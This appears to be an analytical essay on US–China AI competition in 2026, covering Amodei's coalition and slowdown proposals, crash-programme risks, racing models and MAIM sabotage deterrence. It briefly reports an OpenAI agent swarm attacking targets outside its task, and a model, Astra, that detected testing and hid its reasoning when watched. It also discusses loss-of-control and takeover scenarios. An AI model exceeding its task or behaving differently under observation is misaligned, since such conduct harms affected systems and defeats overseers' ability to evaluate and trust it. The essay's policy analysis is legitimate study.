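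Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their tests of dangerous models and defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. They might also approve new medicines jointly, so that the benefits of AI reached their citizens sooner. Amodei argued against a view common in Washington, that AI is an export like any other and the United States should spread its technology as widely as possible. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

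The terms of membership were milder than in 2024. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and countries less naturally aligned with the democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei no longer asked members to support a strategy of promoting democracy, but they would have to renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would still aim to "contain and outcompete" governments that refused.

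A bigger change came in September, when Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted the democracies to scale quickly, wanted them to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend). By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

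Amodei's proposal began with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, which would require a waiver from antitrust law. Governments would also seek agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei thought a global pause unlikely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not get there first. He wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

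Amodei still wanted the democracies to lead, but by the autumn of 2026 he wanted them to use their lead to make time for safety rather than to win, as he had proposed in 2024. He wrote that they could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. The New Indian Express objects that this asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It could do both if the lead grew because China had fewer chips and stole less, rather than because American companies trained faster. But restricting chips and preventing theft are also the measures most likely to convince Beijing that the slowdown is a trick.

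### The case for a democratic lead

Supporters believe that somebody will lead. If American companies stopped, their Chinese competitors could carry on, and the world would face most of the same dangers with a different government in charge. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing" and might then dominate the democracies militarily. The claim that American companies are preventing these risks is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's essay, which reports alignment failures across the American industry, including at Anthropic. However, his warning about military domination doesn't depend on American companies being more careful.

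Another argument for a democratic lead is accountability, since voters, courts and a free press can expose a government's abuses and sometimes end them. An autocrat has always needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and Amodei fears that fully automated drones would remove that last check. An autocracy with the best AI might then last forever, whereas a democracy that misused its lead could still change course. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, also wants the United States to stay ahead, according to GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*. He adds that China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology.

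Finally, a lead gives its holder time and something to bargain with. A company seven months ahead can use some of that time to test a model, while a company level with its rival falls behind with every week of delay. The coalition can also bargain with access to advanced chips, which China badly wants and cannot yet make in sufficient numbers.

Allies matter most in controlling the AI supply chain. Belfield points out that each item governments control to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies. Several of those companies are in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. The United States could not keep the technology from China without help from those governments, so the strategy requires allies to take part in the controls as well as support American policy.

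### Whether the winner could control what it builds

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has run an AI safety research group since 2017, rejects the idea that anyone could win a race to AGI. He calls it a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. His reason is that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the democracies scale quickly, China will too, and both will cut corners. Most alignment work, he says, trains models not to say bad things rather than not to have bad goals.

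His alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that does specific jobs, such as helping doctors or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it already does for medicines and jet engines. Developers could not deploy AGI until they had quantified the risk and shown that it was tiny. The United States and China would each set these standards for their own protection, just as they already regulate drugs, and could later press other countries to follow.

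Amadori and colleagues' classification helps to locate this disagreement. They sort expert opinion about advanced AI into three doctrines.

| Doctrine | What superintelligence or advanced AI would do | What a coalition's lead would then be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Give the first developer overwhelming power over everyone else | Almost everything |
| Extinction | Escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity | Nothing, and racing for it brings the disaster closer |
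| Replacement | Do much of people's work without overturning the balance of power | Markets and influence, but no mastery over rivals |

The last column is an inference from their definitions. The first two doctrines share predictions about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, and differ only on whether its makers can control it. The entente strategy works only if AI is powerful enough for a lead to matter and obedient enough for the leader to use. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge between doctrines, and Amodei is one of them, since he fears losing control of AI but still wants the democracies to build it first.

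Tegmark's appeal to "national self-interest" is weak because it would stop both governments only if both believed him. A government that expected to control its AGI would see an ordinary race with an enormous prize, and the other could not make itself safe by staying out. It has also become harder to say what counts as tool AI. In 2024 Tegmark could point to a Nobel Prize for AI that did one kind of scientific work, but two years later the same general models were both writing software and making progress in biology, physics and law.

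Amodei has moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's position by accepting that speed itself is dangerous. He still believes that careful companies can build AI safely, and he promises to stop if he comes to think otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China, which would show how much of his opposition to a pause is about China.

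One commenter on Tegmark's essay seems right to suggest that the two men mostly disagree about whether a loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule is more likely. If authoritarian rule is much more likely, a fairly risky race can be worth running, but nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability.

### Why China might refuse

The last step of the strategy requires China to accept that it has lost. Fearon's commitment problem applies because Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs would come when China could no longer do anything if it were broken. Amodei's original offer was worse for the Communist Party, because a coalition set up to promote democracy would threaten the Party's hold on power even if every member kept its word. In both plans, China's share of the benefits would depend on governments that could later take it away.

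Aschenbrenner wanted to make the offer early enough to avert a last-ditch attack. But China would accept only once it expected to lose, and it might still be able to prevent that loss. Because the plan announces its final aim years in advance, China would also have time to prepare. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to AGI. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

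China's first reaction to the milder plan of September 2026 was hostile. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the proposed slowdown as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". The accusation had some basis, because the proposal came with tighter chip controls.

Supporters can answer that China is already competing as hard as it can, so a coalition would not create the rivalry. The later version of Amodei's plan also seeks agreements before anyone has won. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons would protect both the United States and China without requiring either to admit defeat. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so limited deals are possible while the competition continues. None of this makes the final bargain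 more attractive to China. Belfield's rule that certified states may buy chips comes closer to doing so, because China could check with each shipment whether the promise was being kept.

Some critics think a coalition is the wrong body to set the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei's June essay, argues that risks on the scale he describes do not stop at the coalition's border. It proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verification, and that the power to certify or restrict dangerous systems go to a body that countries outside the coalition also accept as legitimate. Such a body would be fairer, but the United Nations failed to create one for nuclear weapons in 1946, when only one country had them.

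### Whether the democracies would stay united, and democratic

Amodei's coalition relies on coordination among sovereign states, so nothing in it would stop the strongest member from cutting off the rest. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* notes that Washington has already used its allies' military dependence as leverage and could do the same with AI. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, asks what would happen to a country that America cut off: "Are your factories going to still run?" The United States cut allies off from two models in June 2026, the month Amodei published his plan for the coalition.

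Allies have few ways to protect themselves. The Economist argues that a state-backed attempt to build rival frontier models would be doomed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. It recommends local data centres and the ability to switch to open-weight models in an emergency. The best open-weight models are Chinese, however, so an ally that prepares for an American cutoff this way may end up relying on China. A joint project like Belfield's could hold the coalition together better than a promise to share chips, if the allies owned part of it and the models also ran on their territory.

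The coalition's members might also become less democratic. The argument from accountability depends on voters and courts still being able to restrain a government equipped with powerful AI, and Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winner of an AI race would necessarily remain stable at home. Amodei takes this danger seriously and wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans. He would also let judges or a legal review panel switch such weapons off, and stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk for AI analysis. But these are proposals, and the American lead already exists. A supporter of the entente strategy should want such laws in place before the lead grows, because a government that no longer needs anyone's cooperation has little reason to pass them.

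Amodei has a commercial interest in the proposal because he heads one of the companies the coalition would rely on. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that his rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors that could not afford to comply. That may well be true, and it is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the rules, but it doesn't settle whether a slower pace would be safer.

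### How long a lead would have to last

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if a lead of months becomes permanent. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, since the country with the best model may not have the most factories, drones or engineers. He argues that an advantage matters when one side can do something to its rival that the rival cannot counter, and that a higher place on a leaderboard does not establish this. Amadori and colleagues describe the usual reply from believers in dominance, which is that once AI does the research, any gap keeps growing, and the leader can use AI to design better weapons and build them faster. But the gap would keep growing only if rivals could not copy the leader's work.

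Amodei's later plan requires less, because even a one-year lead is useful if the democracies spend that year making AI safer. His rule that they can slow down only by the length of their lead may be too strict, since Chinese developers rely so heavily on following American ones that an American slowdown could hold them back too. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

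Persuading anyone in Washington to use the lead to slow down may be the harder problem. Qian finds that several supposed Chinese advantages, which Americans cite as reasons not to slow down, are weaker than their reputation. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the chips China lacks. Qian thinks Americans stay anxious despite such facts because their concern is how far ahead the United States ought to be, and she expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation. Amodei's November proposals include legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress passed them, companies would have to slow down at a point fixed in advance, whether or not officials felt the lead was large enough.

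## The proposal for a crash programme to reach superintelligence first

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the United States to reach AGI first and, unlike that year's coalition plans, its proposal included no offer to China.

The recommendation had little direct effect. Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), that it had not yet much influenced military or industrial policy. Most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, still spoke of a race but changed what counted as winning. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the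 administration's officials disagreed about whether AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, said that winning meant the world running on American technology. That goal involves selling chips and models everywhere, which gives the government little reason to build a secret laboratory.

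American companies are trying to build superintelligence anyway, so most of the arguments about a crash programme also apply to what they are doing.

### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman ask what else follows from the assumptions of those who advocate a race to superintelligence. They do not try to settle whether superintelligence is near or whether anyone could control it. The advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival, since otherwise they would have no reason to expect China to compete for it.

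The advantage would be decisive only if the jump in capability were very fast, because other states could match or interrupt a gradual one. It would also have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. But Chinese strategists can foresee such a jump if American ones can. A rational Chinese government would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

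Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack, and find a problem with each. China might not have noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States has no reason to hurry. The United States might keep the project secret, but foreign intelligence services could watch its data centres, electricity use, suppliers and researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the Americans had no time to spare for safety. China might also steal the work, in which case the United States wouldn't keep the lead it had paid for. Security good enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack, and moving everything to a few guarded sites would make the attack easier.

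The project might also lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if the racers' assumptions are true. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. To be decisive, it would have to outclass every other AI system at the time, which implies progress so fast that control methods designed for one model might fail on the next.

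Finally, success would itself be dangerous, because the company, official or agency that controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the United States as the United States had over China. If the project moved quickly and in secret, Congress and the courts would have little chance to impose conditions beforehand.

This argument applies only to people who fully accept both assumptions. People who expect AI to give a large but limited advantage can avoid much of the trap, because China would fear that advantage less, but they also have less reason to want a crash programme. Most governments are probably unsure which view is right. That uncertainty would give the American government some reason to race and the Chinese government some reason to stop it.

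Rendall and colleagues list slightly different dangers: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control. Racers tend to overlook the danger of being overtaken, but at most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. Rendall and colleagues also describe ways a war could start without a deliberate decision to attack. A country losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. Or a government might enter a crisis unaware that a cyberattack had already crippled its forces, so both sides would expect to win.

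Rendall and colleagues are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack deliberately. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over computers that look harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were plainly improving itself at runaway speed. The acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026 is a step towards such runaway improvement. On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

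### Whether both sides could hold back

Some people who accept all these dangers still want to race, because they think China will race whatever the United States does. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other chooses. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Their illustrative payoffs are below, with the American payoff first.

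| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper swaps the two lopsided results. This must be a mistake, because as printed, holding back would always be the better choice and there would be no dilemma.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a probability p that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, about 11 per cent, so even poor inspection would be enough. But this result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing while China holds back. If that value were 9, Washington would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that China would hold back. If it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however confident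 Washington was.

The disagreement is therefore about how bad it would be to win. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a government would race. In it, the United States believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control of its own. Racing carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome and holding back a 20 per cent risk, so a state that cares only about survival races. To change its mind, inspectors would have to make it more than 90 per cent sure that China was holding back, far more than 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the example leaves out the risks of war and of tyranny at home, which would make racing look worse.

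They are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. They take this reasoning from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish a weapon from civilian technology and the weapon is not integrated into the rest of the economy.

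Vaynman and Volpe are themselves much more pessimistic about arms control for AI. In a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms are often identical, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would reveal too many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance by running it on separate hardware. So far their view looks more accurate, because the companies nearest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms made the largest data centres unnecessary.

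### The argument that faster is safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that moving quickly could stabilise relations between the powers. She thinks the greatest danger is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrives, it could help by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. Governments and companies would each build their own forecasting systems but test them by shared methods, so that rivals at least partly agreed about where a move might lead.

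Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed. Rivals have to be able to see test results, the size of training runs and other signs of progress, and she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. A new Manhattan Project would provide the speed without the openness, so her argument does not support one even if it is right. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which made the murky period look very long. That period now seems likely to be short whether or not governments hurry.

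Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next chapter that speed is itself the danger. He expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and progress since has been closer to his forecast than to Kreps's. In the past, companies sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it. He found that by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did so.

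Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and escalate before any human understands what is happening. The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010. The superpowers had years to work out how nuclear deterrence should work and to set up hotlines, whereas AI could change the military position within weeks.

The collection's editors suggest that resolving the dispute may depend on whether competition makes developers less open. So far it seems to, since the American companies habitually hold back their strongest models, leaving rivals to guess at what Kreps wants them to know.

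### Whether China is racing

A crash programme makes most sense if there is another one to beat. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. However, the government's plans show little interest in superintelligence. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI and concentrates on using AI across industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in a single project, which a serious state-led attempt would require.

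Zhipu had also raised much less money than OpenAI, about $2 billion in all, including from its stock market listing, compared with $13 billion from Microsoft alone. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing on other things, such as efficiency, wide adoption and the use of AI in machines. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

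Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that people linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some of them stood to gain from it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". These claims could be true even though they served the people making them, but they came with little evidence.

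There are two reasons for caution about the reassuring view that China is not racing. First, a secret programme would not appear in a Five-Year Plan. Second, China may be holding back only because it lacks the resources to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If chips are the main constraint, China might race once it has enough of them. Even without racing, Chinese companies could reach superintelligence soon after the Americans, since copying has kept them only months behind.

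Even so, the evidence counts against a crash programme now. An American project would be racing against companies that follow mostly for commercial reasons, and it might create the state-led rival it was meant to defeat. Talk of a race already has some effect in China. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

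### How much safety a lead can buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race partly because it could later "cash in" some of its lead to work on alignment. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that helps show when this could work. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

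Each team values building a working AI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore gives up as long as s is no greater than D/e. The most safety the leader can afford is

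s = min(1, D/e)

and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. Here is what happens as the lead and the enmity change:

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 55% |

Increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 cuts the risk from 40 to 10 per cent, which is a simple version of Aschenbrenner's argument. But if the effort to gain that lead doubles the enmity, the risk rises to 55 per cent and everyone would have been safer with the smaller lead. The risk depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so increasing the lead by half lowers the risk only if enmity grows by less than half, here to less than 0.75. The survival-minded government in Katzke and Futerman's example, which thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control, already has an enmity of 1.

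The model also has a result that is awkward for Kreps. The paper's formulas give the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1, when capabilities can vary over a range twice as wide as the safety scale. The chance is zero if neither team knows either's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts corners. Openness might therefore lead to more careless engineering, even if it made war less likely.

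Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves a great deal out, as they acknowledge. Some team always builds the AI, so the teams cannot agree to hold back. Nobody can steal the leader's work, sabotage it or go to war over it. The model counts the outcome as a success even if the leader uses a working AI to rule everyone else. It also assumes that teams know exactly how safe their systems are, which no real developer does.

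The model also caps enmity at 1, though some people might prefer disaster to defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare the likely attitude of officials in an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The percentages are only illustrations, because nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead, or the state of relations between Washington and Beijing, into values of D and e. The model is still a useful warning against counting the benefits of a larger lead without asking how the effort to get it affects the rival.

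### Whether leaders spend their lead

In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because the lead has no other use. Real companies can also use a lead to win customers, investors and staff.

Anthropic provided a test in November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He promised to extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. On his figures, six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over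 China.

The practical effect was probably smaller, because only one training run was delayed. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors continued theirs. AI development is also speeding up. The evaluation group METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

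Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. In October, Anthropic's share prospectus had already listed the delay as a risk to investors. The blog accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties. But Anthropic released new models in November as usual, and its shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement. Some of that rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock, but investors evidently did not think the delay would cost much.

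Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year by holding back its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, from February to June. Amodei said the delay had probably lost the company a significant part of its several-month lead.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September the company halted the release of a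 later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

These companies do delay for safety, but usually only for weeks. One reason is that several companies share the American lead over China. If Anthropic waits six weeks, it loses ground first to OpenAI and Google, which are much closer behind than any Chinese developer. Amodei hopes good practices will spread, and asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety measure attracted them to Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to superintelligence to set a good example also gives its competitors a reason to race.

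A single national project would not have this problem, because it could use up the whole American lead without losing ground to another American company. This may be the best argument for a new Manhattan Project, but it depends on the government wanting to use the lead that way. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it aims for global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. The project would also give very few people control of the technology, as Katzke and Futerman fear.

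A law that slowed every American company equally would avoid that concentration of power. Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, whereas Anthropic's voluntary rule is 14 days. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction. But he doubts that domestic measures will be enough, because making superintelligence safe would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without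 losing.

A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai agrees that a slowdown would need both countries. But it also sees Anthropic's talk of safety as a way to strengthen the company's market position, so even a delay that requires sacrifice may do little to persuade Chinese readers that the Americans mean it.

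## The proposal to deter any bid for dominance by threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman saw the risk of a Chinese attack as a reason for the United States not to start a crash programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such attacks to deter any country from starting one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Under the paper's proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to build superintelligence alone should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

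### Why a rival would not wait

A leader that builds superintelligence would either control it and have its rivals at its mercy, or lose control of it and bring disaster on them too. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival government facing these two outcomes would act while it still could. They are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree with Aschenbrenner that such a recursion could make a lead of months overwhelming.

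The rival would start by spying on the project to find out what it was doing. It could then turn to covert sabotage, for example by having an insider or a hacker tamper with training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other side a chance to back down.

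Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, meaning that it needs no treaty, only governments that understand their situation. AI projects are exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The original paper denies advocating attacks, but it recommends steps to keep the threat workable, such as building data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each kind of attack would mean, allowing inspections, and not hardening AI projects against sabotage.

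MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, while under MAIM it threatens to attack a rival that has only built computers. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because China could do far more than Iran to retaliate against the United States.

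### Whether the threat could work

The threat can deter only if four conditions hold, and critics have found problems with all of them. A state must be able to detect a forbidden project, and both sides must know roughly what is forbidden. The attack must also do enough damage, and the attacker must be able to tolerate the retaliation.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that governments can reliably observe each other's progress. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even a spy inside the laboratory might not help much. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a finished model can gain abilities later through further training or better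 software around it.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a red line. But they define it as fully autonomous research, whereas the acceleration that Amodei reported in 2026 came from AI helping human researchers. A company can therefore move far towards the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Abecassis adds that a line drawn at full automation comes very late. If a recursion took only days or weeks, a rival would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years.

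They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks it would answer with nuclear weapons, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but a slightly better model is harder to notice than an attack on a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues hope inspections will make the line clearer, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

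Critics also doubt that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers monitor training closely and can restart from a saved copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, which slowed both programmes but did not stop them. Physical strikes would have to cover many sites. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early critique from RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr later explained in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

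Rehman and colleagues also raised an objection that applies even if sabotage works perfectly. A state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose if a rival attacked. It might as well try. Suppose that dominance is worth V, that sabotage stops a project with probability q, and that a successful attack costs the target k on top of its lost chance to win. Racing is then worth

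(1 − q)V − qk

and halting is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if k is greater than V(1 − q)/q. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the extra damage has to exceed a ninth of the value of dominating the world. If it works half the time, the damage has to exceed the whole of that value. Wasted data centres are unlikely to cost that much, so the attacker would have to threaten something else. Abecassis thinks this would turn MAIM from a threat to stop a project into a threat to punish a country, which is much more likely to end in war.

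Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down, and refusing inspection would reveal its intentions. They also think most governments would rather have nobody race than everybody. If so, states already have some reason to halt, and a smaller threat would be enough to persuade them. But a state gets the benefit of halting only if its rival has halted too, and confirming that again requires reliable inspection.

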